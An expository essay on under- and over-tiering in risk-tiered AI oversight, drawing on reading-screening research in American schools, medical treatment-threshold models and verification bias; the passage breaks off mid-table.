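# Misclassification in Risk-Tiered AI Oversight, with Evidence from Tiered Screening in Schools

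## How tiered screening works and how it goes wrong

Risk-tiered oversight sorts many cases into tiers and attaches different duties and resources to each tier. In AI governance, the cases are AI systems, and the tier determines how much testing, documentation and outside inspection a system receives. Schools have sorted pupils in a similar way for decades, giving some of them ordinary classroom teaching and others extra help. The sorting usually begins with screening, in which the overseer runs a quick, inexpensive check on many cases to decide which tier or fuller assessment each one gets.

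Tiered screening can make two kinds of mistake. Under-tiering puts a case in a lower tier than its true risk or need warrants, and over-tiering puts it in a higher one. Over-tiering tends to be noticed because whoever bears the extra duties has reason to complain. Under-tiering is harder to notice and can last, because a dangerous AI system in a low tier escapes the inspections that could have shown it to be dangerous. Schools are useful for studying both errors because researchers have counted them there, but it is less certain how far the lessons apply to AI. One difference is that AI developers often assign the tiers of their own products, a practice known as self-classification, while pupils do not choose their own reading groups.

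### Why overseers use tiers

The reason to screen in tiers is that there are too few people to examine every case closely. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), a paper on how third parties might audit AI, says that when auditors are scarce, choosing targets by risk or by complaint directs their attention to where it matters most. The US Food and Drug Administration already does this with products on the market, collecting reports of adverse events and flagging drugs and devices with repeated complaints for a second inspection.

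A primary school faces the same shortage. Many American schools use a framework called Response to Intervention (RTI), in which Tier 1 is good ordinary teaching and Tier 2 adds targeted help. In *Universal Screening for Reading Problems*, Jenkins and Johnson take a school of 400 pupils and assume, from national test results, that a quarter of them are heading for reading failure. Extra help works best in very small groups, and a meta-analysis cited in RTI Action Network's *Screening for Reading Problems in an RTI Framework* found moderate to large gains with no more than five pupils to a teacher. At that ratio, the 100 pupils who need help would fill 20 groups, while helping all 400 would take 80 groups, more than any school could staff.

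The European Union's AI Act reserves many of its most demanding duties for "high-risk" systems, a category that includes software that ranks job applicants but not spam filters. Requiring the same risk management and documentation for every spam filter would be expensive and prevent very little harm.

### The two-by-two table

Suppose a regulator is responsible for 1,000 AI systems, of which 100 need intensive oversight. The base rate is then 10 per cent. The regulator screens all 1,000 with a short questionnaire and later learns which of them need intensive oversight, though real regulators seldom find this out for every system. Each system then falls into one of four cells.

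| | Truly needs intensive oversight | Truly does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen sends it to the higher tier | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Screen leaves it in the lower tier | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of cases that belong in the higher tier and are sent there by the screen, which here is 80 of 100, or 0.80. Specificity is the share of cases that belong in the lower tier and are left there, which here is 810 of 900, or 0.90. The 20 under-tiered systems are false negatives, and the 90 over-tiered systems are false positives.

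Sensitivity and specificity are calculated down the columns, which requires knowing each system's true risk. A regulator has only the screening result, so it can only read along the rows. Of the 830 systems that the screen cleared, 810 are actually low-risk, which is 97.6 per cent. An agency could publish that figure in good faith, and it would sound excellent, even though the screen had cleared a fifth of the dangerous systems. The figure is high mostly because of the base rate. Without any screening, 90 per cent of the systems would be low-risk, so the screen has only raised the figure from 90 to 97.6.

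The share of cleared systems that are safe rises as danger becomes rarer. If only 10 of the 1,000 systems were dangerous, the same screen would catch 8 of them and clear 893 systems, of which 891, or 99.8 per cent, would be safe. It would still miss a fifth of the dangerous systems. The flags in the top row would also become less reliable. At the original base rate, 80 of the 170 flagged systems were dangerous, a little under half. At the lower base rate, the regulator would flag 107 systems to catch 8 dangerous ones, and the developers of the other 99 could fairly object.

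Overall accuracy, the share of all cases placed in the right tier, is an even worse guide. The questionnaire places 890 of 1,000 systems correctly, but a rule that flagged nothing would place 900 correctly and catch no dangerous systems. RTI Action Network works through a milder example from schools, in which a screen classifies 65 of 85 pupils correctly, or 76 per cent, but misses 10 of the 25 pupils at risk.

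The classic real case is John Finley's tornado forecasts. In March 1884 Finley, of the US Army Signal Corps, began issuing forecasts twice a day for eighteen regions of the country. CAWCR's *Finley Tornados*, a page from an Australian weather research centre, reproduces his results. He predicted a tornado in 100 of 2,803 forecasts, and 28 of those predictions were right. Another 23 tornadoes occurred where he had forecast none. Finley was correct 96.6 per cent of the time, and a critic pointed out that saying "no tornado" every time would have been correct 98.2 per cent of the time. But that rule would have missed every tornado, including the 28 that Finley predicted, which were more than half the total. False alarms could also do harm, and according to the National Weather Service's *The Start of Tornado Forecasts*, General William B. Hazen ordered an end to the forecasts in 1887, citing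 the harm that predictions could do.

Psychologists had the same problem with clinical tests. Meehl and Rosen (1955), in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, argued that an efficient test must yield more correct decisions than the base rate alone would. The regulator's questionnaire meets this standard only if it catches more systems than it over-tiers, which requires a base rate above 11.1 per cent. The standard is a good check on inflated claims but a weak reason to abandon a screen, because counting correct decisions treats a needless inspection as being as bad as a missed danger.

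### Where to set the cut

Most screens yield a score or a probability, and someone has to choose the cut score at which a case moves from one tier to the next. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) explains this choice with an invented example about glaucoma, an eye disease often accompanied by high pressure in the eye. In the example, healthy eyes have pressure readings from 0 to 40 and diseased eyes from 10 to 50. Readings between 10 and 40 could come from either group, so a cut anywhere in that range misclassifies some people. Lowering the cut catches more glaucoma but also flags more healthy people, and raising it does the opposite. Only better evidence, with less overlap between the two groups, can reduce both errors at once.

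The same paper gives figures for breast cancer. A radiologist who acts when the probability of cancer reaches 0.05 might find 80 of every 100 cancers and wrongly alarm 20 of every 100 women without cancer. Acting at 0.02 might find 95 and wrongly alarm 50. Whether the extra detections justify the extra false alarms depends on how common cancer is among the women screened. Among 1,000 women of whom 100 have cancer, the lower threshold finds 15 more cancers and raises 270 more false alarms, or 18 for each extra cancer found. Among 1,000 women of whom 10 have cancer, it raises 198 more false alarms for each extra cancer found.

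A formula for the best cut needs three quantities. Let c be the cost of needless oversight, H the harm that a high-risk case does if nobody attends to it, and e the share of that harm which the higher tier prevents. Suppose the evidence gives a system a probability p of being high-risk. If it is high-risk, escalation (moving it to the higher tier) saves eH. If it is not, escalation wastes c. Escalation is worthwhile on average when

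p × eH > (1 − p) × c

and solving for p gives the rule:

escalate when p > c / (c + eH).

The physicians Pauker and Kassirer introduced the original threshold rule, for medical treatment, in 1975. Under their rule, a doctor should treat when the probability of disease exceeds 1 / (1 + benefit/harm), where benefit is the gain from treating a patient who has the disease and harm is the damage from treating one who does not. If the benefit is nine times the harm, the threshold is 10 per cent (Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues, 2014, *How do physicians decide to treat*).

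Suppose that needless oversight of one AI system costs €50,000 and an unattended high-risk system does €1 million of harm. If the higher tier prevents 90 per cent of that harm, the threshold for escalation is 50,000 / (50,000 + 900,000), or 5.3 per cent, so the regulator should escalate on fairly slight suspicion. If the higher tier prevents only 10 per cent, the threshold rises to 33 per cent because escalation does less good, even though the danger is the same. A regulator who wants a low threshold should therefore provide some evidence that the higher tier works.

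At 90 per cent effectiveness, each miss costs €900,000 in preventable harm. Flagging nothing is the most accurate rule but also the most expensive, losing €90 million across the 1,000 systems. Sending every system to the higher tier would waste €45 million. The questionnaire loses €22.5 million, of which €18 million comes from its 20 misses and €4.5 million from its 90 needless escalations.

In later medical work, *Threshold analysis in the presence of both the diagnostic and the therapeutic* (2017) extends the original rule to treatments that sometimes fail. It also calculates how likely treatment must be to succeed before it makes sense at a given probability of illness. For an AI system with a 10 per cent chance of being high-risk, using the values above, the higher tier would have to prevent at least 45 per cent of the harm to justify escalation. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018),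 in *The threshold model revisited*, also put the efficacy of treatment in the denominator, but they count the harm of treatment for everyone who receives it, including the sick. The equivalent for oversight is c / (eH), which suits a regulator whose inspections cost the same whatever they find. The two versions give similar thresholds when the higher tier is effective (5.3 and 5.6 per cent), but differ much more when it is weak (33 and 50 per cent).

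The derivation holds c and e fixed, but in practice they move together. RTI Action Network points out that too many false positives can make reading groups much larger than those in which the research found gains. Over-tiering then wastes lessons and also makes the help worse for the pupils who need it. An inspectorate with 170 flagged systems and enough staff for 80 would have the same problem, because time spent on wrongly flagged systems would leave less for the others, and e would fall for all of them.

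People also apply such rules less consistently than the algebra suggests. When Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues gave treatment decisions to 41 participants, nearly all practising physicians, fewer chose to treat as the ratio of benefit to harm fell, as the rule predicts. But a model that also allowed for regret and intuition explained their choices better than expected costs alone. The sample was small and the cases were written vignettes. Still, an official who dreads one kind of error will probably set the cutoff to avoid it, whatever the costs are.

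A screen can also use two cuts instead of one. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derives two thresholds for cases where a further test is available. The doctor withholds treatment below the lower threshold, treats at once above the upper one, and tests first in between. In tiered oversight, the further test acts as a gate that a case must pass before it reaches the next assessment. The test is worth adding when the first screen has left real doubt and the result could change the tier.

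### Why misses stay hidden

All of these calculations assume a completed table, but in practice the bottom row is mostly blank. Tiers are meant to let the regulator inspect the systems it flagged and leave the others largely alone, so it lacks most of the data that would reveal its misses. In medicine, Ransohoff and Feinstein described this problem in 1978 as work-up bias. Begg and Greenes called it verification bias and in 1983 published a correction that researchers still use.

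*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives a worked example. Doctors scan 500 patients for cancer, and 100 scans look abnormal. Of those 100 patients, 75 have a biopsy, which confirms cancer in 50. Of the 400 patients with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5. Among the patients who have biopsies, the scan detects 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91 per cent.

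The correction scales each group up to its full size. Fifty cancers in 75 biopsies implies about 67 among the 100 patients with abnormal scans, and five in 40 implies 50 among the 400 with normal scans. The scan therefore found about 67 of 117 cancers. The correction lowers its sensitivity from 91 to 57 per cent and raises its specificity from 58 to 91 per cent.

The correction depends on very few patients. If the 40 biopsies after normal scans had found two cancers instead of five, the corrected sensitivity would have been 77 per cent. It would have been 87 per cent with one cancer and 100 per cent with none. Cronin and Vickers found the same problem in published research. One study of a test for cervical cancer reported a corrected sensitivity of 100 per cent, but a single false negative would have lowered it to 70 per cent. A good screen misses few cases, so an overseer's estimate of its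 sensitivity will be especially unstable.

The regulator with 1,000 AI systems would fare no better. Suppose it audits all 170 flagged systems and a random 42 of the 830 it cleared, and the audits never err. On average, those 42 audits would find one of the 20 missed systems. The screen would then appear to have caught 80 of the 81 systems it should have flagged, or 99 per cent. Correcting for the cleared systems that weren't audited gives the true sensitivity of 80 per cent, but only if the audits find exactly one miss. If they found two, the corrected estimate would be 67 per cent. About a third of the time they would find none, and the corrected estimate would be 100 per cent.

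The random choice in that example matters because the Begg and Greenes correction assumes that only the screening result influences who gets the definitive test. Doctors, judges and inspectors also act on other things they notice, and computer scientists study the resulting gaps in the data as the "selective labels" problem. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) uses bail as an example. A court learns whether a defendant would fail to appear only if the judge releases him, so the record contains no outcomes for the people judges chose to hold. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the same problem in AI, where evaluators try to judge new decision aids using data from the decision process they hope to improve.

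A screen trained only on people who were selected for testing can look accurate among them but do worse than guessing among everyone else. In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) trained three AI models to identify patients with blocked coronary arteries from electrocardiograms (ECGs), which are recordings of the heart's electrical activity. The training labels came only from patients whom doctors had sent for catheterisation, an invasive test. Each model's score was the chance that it ranked a patient with the condition above one without it, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. The models scored between 0.740 and 0.770 among catheterised patients, but between 0.381 and 0.478 among untested patients.

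This happens because of how doctors choose whom to test. Some heart disease doesn't show up on an ECG, and a doctor who sends a patient with a normal-looking ECG for an invasive test usually has another reason to worry, such as the symptoms or a blood result. Among tested patients, a normal ECG can therefore go with serious disease. A model that uses only the ECG can then learn to treat a normal result as a sign of higher risk, when for everyone else it is a sign of lower risk.

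The size of the effect is uncertain because untested patients have no catheterisation result. The team instead used serious cardiac events within 30 days, a measure that misses some disease and includes events with other causes. This is unlikely to explain the whole collapse, since models the team trained on heart attacks with clear ECG signs still scored 0.680 to 0.709, and a simulation with known true risks reproduced the failure. A regulator that built a screening questionnaire from past audits would run a similar risk if its inspectors had examined low-scoring systems only after a tip-off.

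The direct way to find hidden misses is to check some cases whatever their screening result. In prostate cancer screening, doctors long used a prostate-specific antigen (PSA) level of 4.0 nanograms per millilitre as the cut for a biopsy, so men below it rarely had one. The Prostate Cancer Prevention Trial took biopsies from untreated men at the end of the study regardless of their PSA. *Kallikreins as Biomarkers for Prostate Cancer* reports from that trial that about 15 per cent of men with a normal physical examination and a PSA under 4.0 may have had cancer. Many such tumours would never have harmed the men, so the figure is better evidence of missed cases than of lives lost. *Investigating the prostate specific antigen, body mass index and age relationship*, which lacked that kind of data, warns that its sensitivity figures were higher than the true ones because men below the cut had not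 had a biopsy.

Schools can measure outcomes in every tier with the same test, which most AI regulators cannot do. If all pupils take the same reading test at the end of the year, the results can reveal children whom the screen missed in September. The test fills in the bottom row of the table but makes the top row less accurate, because a pupil who was truly at risk, received help and then passed is counted as a false positive.

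## Reading screeners in the early grades

Researchers have used year-end reading tests to count the struggling readers that a September screen missed. Most of this work covers kindergarten and first grade, when American children are about five to seven. A school can identify nine in ten of the pupils who will struggle, but often only by wrongly flagging at least as many others.

### From a one-minute test to a tier

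Response to Intervention usually has three tiers: ordinary teaching in Tier 1, small-group help in Tier 2, and intensive teaching in Tier 3 for the pupils furthest behind. Pilger Suhr (2021), in *An Argument-Based Approach to Early Literacy Curriculum-Based Measure Validation*, describes a trial in which first-graders had a 90-minute reading block every day. Those who scored between the 10th and 30th percentiles on a national test had another 30 minutes in a small group, and those below the 10th went to Tier 3. Response to Intervention spread after 2004, when Congress allowed schools to spend special education money on pupils who were only at risk of reading difficulties.

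The best-known screening tests are the Dynamic Indicators of Basic Early Literacy Skills (DIBELS). In Nonsense Word Fluency, a child reads invented words such as "sep" and "fut" for one minute while an examiner counts the correct letter sounds. In Oral Reading Fluency, the child reads a passage aloud for one minute while the examiner counts the words read correctly. Two cut scores divide children into three bands: at risk, some risk and low risk. *Evaluation of DIBELS 6th Edition Diagnostic System* reports that schools tested more than 600,000 pupils with the sixth edition in 2012–13, but that no earlier peer-reviewed work had examined both cut scores for every test from kindergarten to third grade.

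Many schools move a flagged pupil straight into Tier 2. In a 2007 review of school screening, Jenkins, Hudson and Johnson called this the direct route and contrasted it with a slower one, in which the school monitors flagged pupils for several weeks before deciding. RTI Action Network points out that the direct route needs a more accurate screen, because no later assessment corrects the screen's mistakes.

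A school must also define the reading failure it is trying to predict. Reading difficulty has no natural boundary, so "failure" means a score below a chosen cutoff on a later test. Schools have set that cutoff at the 10th, 15th, 25th and 40th percentiles. The choice largely determines the base rate before anyone screens a child. Legislators make a similar choice when they define a "high-risk" AI system.

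### The price of catching nine in ten

Florida's school records show how well the tests work at scale. They cover 12,055 pupils in 309 schools who entered kindergarten in 2003, most of them in schools with federal Reading First money. In the spring of first grade, 28.6 per cent scored below the 40th percentile on the Stanford Achievement Test, a multiple-choice reading test. The best early predictor was Oral Reading Fluency at the start of first grade. To catch 90 per cent of the pupils who would score below the 40th percentile, a school had to flag everyone who read 18 words or fewer in a minute. That cutoff had a specificity of 59 per cent and flagged more than half of all pupils. Nonsense Word Fluency at the end of kindergarten had a specificity of 38 per cent, and a school using it would have had to flag 69 per cent of its pupils to catch the same share.

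In a year group of 60, about 17 pupils would be on course to fall below the line, and they would need four groups of up to five. The first-grade screen would send about 31 pupils to Tier 2, which would require seven groups.

Choosing the cut-off score that gives the most correct decisions makes the false alarms manageable but misses many more struggling readers. With that cut-off, the first-grade screen classified 76.9 per cent of pupils correctly, compared with 71.4 per cent for flagging nobody, but identified only 52 per cent of those who needed help. The kindergarten screen identified 38 per cent. When researchers lowered the threshold for needing help to the 20th percentile, which 9.9 per cent of pupils fell below, the most accurate cut-offs classified about 90 per cent of pupils correctly but identified almost none of those who needed help.

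The published DIBELS cut scores produced far fewer errors in the same Florida data, with 254 misses and 611 false alarms, but largely because they didn't clearly classify the hardest cases. They put 5,219 pupils, or 43 per cent, in the "some risk" band, and earlier research had found that pupils in that band were as likely to read well later as to read badly.

Florida's results are towards the poor end of the published range. Pilger Suhr reviews a 2014 meta-analysis by Kilgus and colleagues of 34 studies of oral reading tests, which found specificities of 71 to 73 per cent when sensitivity was at least 80 per cent. She also cites a 2016 study of word-reading lists that found first-grade specificities of 72 to 88 per cent when sensitivity was at least 90 per cent. The word lists may have done better because many children can barely read a passage at the start of first grade, so their scores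 on passage tests bunch near zero and the test cannot separate them. Even so, RTI Action Network's *Screening for Reading Problems in Grades 1 Through 3* says that researchers want 90 per cent on both measures and that very few studies have reached it.

Screening closer to the final test would make prediction easier but leave less time to help students. The gain in accuracy can also be modest. RTI Action Network cites a 2005 study in which a reading test given in the same spring as the state exam had a sensitivity of 79 per cent and a specificity of 76 per cent.

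Teachers may not notice how much a screen misses. In *An Examination of the Properties, Uses and Interpretations of First Grade Reading*, Meyer (2018) followed 269 pupils in one Massachusetts district from first to third grade. Neither of the district's two screening tools was accurate enough to use alone, and one of them, the Developmental Reading Assessment, missed many pupils who later struggled. Yet the twelve first-grade educators she surveyed endorsed both tools for screening. They had little chance to discover the errors themselves, because the third-grade results came two years after the pupils had left their classes.

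### Different cuts for English learners

A cut score that works for a whole state can work differently for groups within it. In Florida, 49.3 per cent of English learners fell below the 40th percentile on the first-grade test, compared with 17.5 per cent of a comparison group of pupils who were neither English learners nor eligible for free or reduced-price school lunches. To identify 90 per cent of the pupils who would fall below that percentile, a school needed a cut score of 21 words a minute in the comparison group and 16 among English learners. Specificity was 62 per cent in the comparison group and 45 per cent among English learners.

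With a single cut of 18, the school would catch more than 90 per cent of the English learners who needed help but less than 90 per cent of the comparison pupils who did. It would also raise extra false alarms among the English learners. Separate cuts would equalise sensitivity, but an English learner who was going to read well would still be more likely than a comparison pupil to be flagged needlessly. This is partly because a low score can have different causes. Petscher, Fien and colleagues (2019) note in *Screening for Dyslexia* that an English learner may score badly because learning a new language is difficult, rather than because of an underlying disability. Meyer also found that accuracy differed for English learners and for pupils from low-income families.

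An overall sensitivity figure can therefore be correct and still misrepresent how well the screen works for a particular group. An AI regulator that tested its questionnaire mostly on hiring software would have the same reason to doubt the questionnaire's results for medical software.

### Testing again before helping

Schools can reduce false alarms by using the first screen only to decide which pupils to check again. Some give a second test at once. Others use progress monitoring, repeating a short test over several weeks to see how fast the child is improving. Compton and colleagues tried this in a 2006 study of 252 first-graders with weak early reading. Adding five weeks of monitoring to a set of screening tests raised overall accuracy only from 81 to 83 per cent, but the combination identified 90 per cent of the pupils at risk. In 2010 Compton and colleagues studied a two-stage process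 for first grade, with the stated aim of eliminating false positives.

Suppose a year group has 100 pupils, 30 of them heading for reading failure, and the first screen is as accurate as the Florida one. It flags 27 of the 30 and 29 of the other 70. The school then gives the 56 flagged pupils a second test with a sensitivity of 90 per cent and a specificity of 70 per cent. If the two tests' errors are independent, the second test clears about 20 of the 29 false alarms, but it also clears 3 of the 27 struggling readers. Tier 2 shrinks from 56 pupils to 33, and misses double from 3 to 6.

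The second test cannot identify the three pupils whom the first one missed, because they never take it. To miss fewer pupils, a school can loosen the first test's cutoff and use the second test to remove the extra false alarms. It can also screen everyone again later. Petscher and colleagues recommend screening all pupils several times a year, which gives a child missed in September another chance to be identified in winter.

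*Direct vs. Multigate*, from the National Center on Improving Literacy, summarises a 2020 study of upper elementary pupils by VanMeveren, Hulac and Wollersheim-Shervey. The researchers compared a single test with a sequence in which only flagged pupils took the next test, and found that a second measure can improve accuracy. According to the summary, more accurate identification makes schools less likely to overlook pupils who need help or to give help unnecessarily. The sequence reduces unnecessary help because the second test can clear pupils whom the first flagged wrongly, but fewer pupils will be overlooked only if the school uses the sequence to justify flagging more of them on the first test. The result may not carry over to six-year-olds, whose reading changes faster.

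A second test helps more if it measures something the first does not. In Florida, researchers added Nonsense Word Fluency to Oral Reading Fluency and cleared a flagged pupil only if no pupil with a second score that high had gone on to struggle. This removed 57 of more than 3,000 false alarms, and a vocabulary test removed 56. When failure was defined as a score below the 20th percentile, the vocabulary test did better, but it raised specificity only from 65 to 67 per cent, or about one fewer false alarm in a school with 60 first-graders. The rule allowed no new misses, and a looser one would have cleared more pupils. Pilger Suhr also cites a 2018 study suggesting that a second test removes fewer false alarms when its scores closely track those of the first.

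Some second stages provide a different kind of information. RTI Action Network describes the Texas Primary Reading Inventory, which follows a quick screen with a fuller assessment of what each flagged pupil finds difficult. Even if the second stage clears nobody, it can help a teacher choose the right lessons. Dynamic assessment is another method, in which the examiner teaches the child something during the test and measures how well the child responds.

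All of this takes staff time, and monitoring also takes weeks. If the school in the example tests its 56 flagged pupils once a week for five weeks, it gives 280 extra tests. Meanwhile, 27 struggling readers wait for Tier 2, and the harm from the delay depends on how much they would have learned there.

### When good teaching makes a screen look worse

Accuracy studies usually compare an autumn screen with a spring test, so they count a pupil who was flagged in autumn and caught up through extra teaching as a false positive. Medical researchers call this the treatment paradox. Pilger Suhr quotes the researcher K. Smolkowski as saying that schools are aiming for a result in which "every struggling reader becomes a false positive".

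The effect on the figures can be large. Suppose the same 100 pupils are screened without the second test, and Tier 2 teaching enables 18 of the 27 correctly flagged pupils to pass.

| | No extra teaching | Effective extra teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged in autumn, fails in spring | 27 | 9 |
| Flagged in autumn, passes in spring | 29 | 47 |
| Not flagged, fails in spring | 3 | 3 |
| Not flagged, passes in spring | 41 | 41 |
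| Apparent sensitivity | 90% | 75% |
| Apparent specificity | 59% | 47% |

The screen is the same in both columns. A school that looked only at the second column might decide it was flagging too many children, tighten the cutoff, and withdraw help from pupils who were benefiting.

*Screening Protocol for Early Identification of Brazilian Children at Risk for Dyslexia* reports that 62 of 156 pupils met the criteria for risk, and that 12 of them were still at risk after being taught about the sounds of language. Some of the other 50 may never have needed help, and others may have recovered because of it. These two kinds of "false alarm" are hard to tell apart, because only a comparison with similar pupils who got no extra teaching could show how many belonged to each group.

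Pilger Suhr looked for the paradox in the trial with the 90-minute reading block. She analysed 1,600 first-graders in schools that researchers had randomly assigned to a more structured reading programme or to their usual teaching. She expected Nonsense Word Fluency to look less accurate in the programme schools, but it mostly did not. When she used autumn scores to predict spring oral reading, the chance that the screen ranked a struggling reader as more at risk than a pupil who was not struggling was 0.81 in the programme schools and 0.79 in the others. At 90 per cent sensitivity, specificity was 42 and 37 per cent respectively, a difference within the margin of error.

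This is weaker evidence against the paradox than it might seem, because both groups of schools gave at-risk pupils an extra half-hour a day. The trial therefore compared two kinds of help and had no group without any. Of the pupils who began the year below the cut-off on the Stanford test, 45.3 per cent in the programme schools and 46.3 per cent in the others had risen above it by spring. Any distortion would have been about the same in both groups. The analysis also left out pupils below the 10th percentile, whose difficulties should be the easiest for a screen to detect.

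When pupils took both tests in spring, programme schools needed a cut score of about 71 letter sounds to catch 90 per cent of pupils with weak oral reading, while the other schools needed 61. With the Stanford test as the measure of reading, the cuts were about 74 and 60. A programme school that used the other schools' cut would have missed more struggling readers. A likely reason for the difference is that the programme improved the skill the screening test measures more than reading in general. It raised at-risk pupils' nonsense-word scores by 0.39 standard deviations over the year, but their total reading scores on the Stanford test by only 0.12, which could have been chance. AI developers who learned to do well on a regulator's questionnaire could similarly change what its scores mean.

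Giving the screen and the outcome test at the same time avoids the paradox, because no teaching happens in between. In the trial as a whole, specificity for oral reading at 90 per cent sensitivity was 39 per cent when pupils took the screen in autumn and the outcome test in spring, and reached 59 per cent when they took both in the same season. Some of that gap may come from teaching, and some from the difficulty of predicting how a six-year-old will read eight months later. A same-season study can't separate the two. It also measures how well a screen finds present difficulties, while schools mostly want to predict future ones.

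### How many misses schools can afford

Jenkins, Hudson and Johnson recommended a sensitivity of at least 90 per cent, while other researchers accept 80. Reading Rockets, a website for teachers of reading, reports that an expert panel wanted screens to identify at least 90 per cent of the pupils who need help. The panel also told schools to adjust any benchmark that produced too many false positives, but a school using a single test like Florida's could not have done this and still identified 90 per cent of those pupils.

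In an example on Reading Rockets, 1,000 kindergartners took a letter-identification test. A strict cutoff flagged the lowest-scoring 100 and missed 131 children who were in the bottom fifth of readers a year later. A looser cutoff flagged 250 and missed 73. It found 58 more struggling readers and added 92 false alarms, or fewer than two for each extra child found. The looser cutoff seems worthwhile if Tier 2 helps, although it still missed 38 per cent of the struggling readers.

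Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much harm a false alarm does. Petscher and colleagues treat it mainly as a drain on resources and consider a miss perhaps more serious, because children at risk of dyslexia need explicit reading lessons as early as possible. Pilger Suhr gives more weight to how over-tiering weakens the help itself, since overloaded schools enlarge the groups and also shorten the lessons or use staff who aren't trained to teach reading. She suggests that such schools consider a sensitivity of 80 per cent or a cut-off that balances misses and false alarms. She also notes that the stakes are higher where Tier 2 replaces ordinary lessons or where pupils rarely move between tiers. An extra half-hour on top of normal teaching does good readers little harm, but missing the main reading lesson for a year might harm them.

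Another approach, which VanDerHeyden proposed in 2013, is to act on each pupil's chance of failing. Schools would provide help when that chance is at least 50 per cent, withhold it at 10 per cent or less, and investigate further in between. In Pilger Suhr's data, pupils flagged in autumn had a 35 per cent chance of a low score on the spring Stanford test, and pupils whom the screen cleared had a 13 per cent chance. Under VanDerHeyden's rule, the school would therefore have to investigate every pupil further, whether flagged or cleared. The screen would probably do better in an ordinary school, where the weakest readers would be among the pupils screened.

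In a 2018 study of 814 third-graders in one Midwestern district, VanDerHeyden and colleagues found that 26 per cent of flagged pupils failed the state test, compared with 16 per cent of all pupils. They concluded that schools with few struggling readers might do better to replace the screen with the previous year's state test. Schools can seldom do this in kindergarten through second grade, because most states don't test children that young.

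State law also requires many schools to screen. By 2018, according to Petscher and colleagues, 21 states had passed laws that included universal screening for dyslexia risk. Pilger Suhr describes state laws that also require schools to notify the parents of every flagged child. Notification lets families press for help, but a false alarm can worry them about a disability their child doesn't have. A screen measures risk and cannot diagnose dyslexia, which takes a much fuller assessment. Pilger Suhr suggests that schools tell parents how likely a reading difficulty is, given the child's result and the school's past record, so families can see when a flag has raised the odds only slightly.

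## Immediate and delayed escalation in reading support

When a school waits before giving flagged pupils extra help, some avoid lessons they don't need, but the others lose weeks of teaching. In a randomised trial, first-graders who started extra help at once read better by spring than those who had to wait. But a much larger federal evaluation found that first-graders who barely qualified for extra help ended the year reading slightly worse than similar pupils who just missed qualifying.

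### The "wait to fail" criticism

American schools used to identify a reading disability by comparing a child's reading with their IQ, and they offered help only when the gap was large. Reading problems are easier to prevent than to correct, but most children did not qualify until they were about ten (Al Otaiba, Wanzek and Yovanoff, *Response to Intervention*, 2015). Critics called this a "wait to fail" model. In 2004 Congress stopped states from requiring the IQ comparison and let schools use a child's response to good teaching instead.

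Tiers can themselves delay support. Many districts start every pupil in Tier 1, move those who make too little progress to Tier 2, and only later move some of them to Tier 3. In 2010, three researchers warned that Response to Intervention could become another way of waiting to fail, and proposed placing the weakest readers in the most intensive tier from the start (Al Otaiba, Connor et al., *To Wait in Tier 1 or Intervene Immediately*, 2014).

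Schools also have some reason to wait, since good classroom teaching is enough for some flagged pupils and more intensive help does not always work better. In 2013 Gilbert and colleagues gave first-graders who had made too little progress in Tier 2 either seven more weeks of Tier 2 or seven weeks of the same lessons one to one. The two groups did not differ significantly in reading. By the end of third grade, only 40 per cent of the pupils who had stayed in Tier 2 and 53 per cent of those who had moved to one-to-one lessons were reading at grade level.

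### A trial of starting at once

Al Otaiba, Connor and colleagues compared the two approaches among 522 first-graders in 34 classrooms in a mid-sized city in the south-eastern United States. In September they screened every pupil, ranked the pupils in each classroom who qualified for the same tier, and paired those with adjacent ranks. They randomly assigned one pupil in each pair to start in the tier that the screening indicated and the other to start in Tier 1 regardless of the result.

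The screening used four very short tests of letter sounds and word reading, plus a rating by the teacher. A pupil qualified for Tier 3 if the teacher reported severe difficulties and all four scores were below the school's 40th percentile. Three low scores, or the teacher's report alone, were enough for Tier 2. The researchers screened everyone again every eight weeks. Pupils who still had three low scores and had improved less than average moved up a tier, and those who did well for two periods in a row moved down. A pupil in the waiting group could therefore reach Tier 2 after eight weeks at the earliest and Tier 3 after sixteen.

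Tier 2 meant two half-hour lessons a week in groups of four to seven, and Tier 3 meant four 45-minute lessons a week in groups of up to three. The researchers' own tutors taught the same lessons to both trial groups, on top of a daily reading block of at least 90 minutes. Only the starting date differed by design, but everyone finished in June, so a late start also meant less help. Over three eight-week periods, a pupil in Tier 3 throughout would receive 72 hours of extra teaching, while a waiting pupil who moved up as fast as the rules allowed would receive 32. The trial therefore measured delay as schools experience it, and could not separate the effect of starting early from that of getting more help.

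By spring, the group that started at once was reading better than the group that waited. The paper reports an effect of 0.36 standard deviations in its abstract and 0.314 in its results section, but the true effect may be smaller than either. The regression table gives a coefficient of 0.17 on a reading score with a standard deviation of about 1, which implies an effect of 0.17 unless the researchers coded the groups so that the coefficient shows only half the difference. The smaller figure is also more plausible. About seven in ten pupils qualified only for Tier 1, so they began the year the same way in both groups. If the benefit went entirely to the other three in ten, an average effect of 0.314 would mean that those pupils gained a full standard deviation from starting earlier, while an average of 0.17 would mean that they gained about half of one.

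A separate analysis tracked the pupils' reading through the year by the tier they first qualified for. Pupils who qualified only for Tier 1 made similar progress in both groups, as expected if the groups were comparable. Those who qualified for Tier 2 or Tier 3 finished with higher scores if they started in that tier immediately. This is better evidence than the overall figure because the advantage appears only among the pupils whose teaching differed.

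The testers knew which group each pupil was in, which could have influenced the scores. The schools also had sound classroom teaching and well-trained tutors, and waiting might do more harm where ordinary lessons are weaker. Starting at once did not close the gap for the weakest readers, and pupils in Tier 3 still finished the year behind those in Tier 1.

### How many pupils were in the wrong tier

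The repeated screening shows what happened to pupils after their first placement. In the group that started at once, they moved as follows.

| First placement | Pupils | After eight weeks | By the third period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 | 180 | 19 needed Tier 2 | 3 needed Tier 3 |
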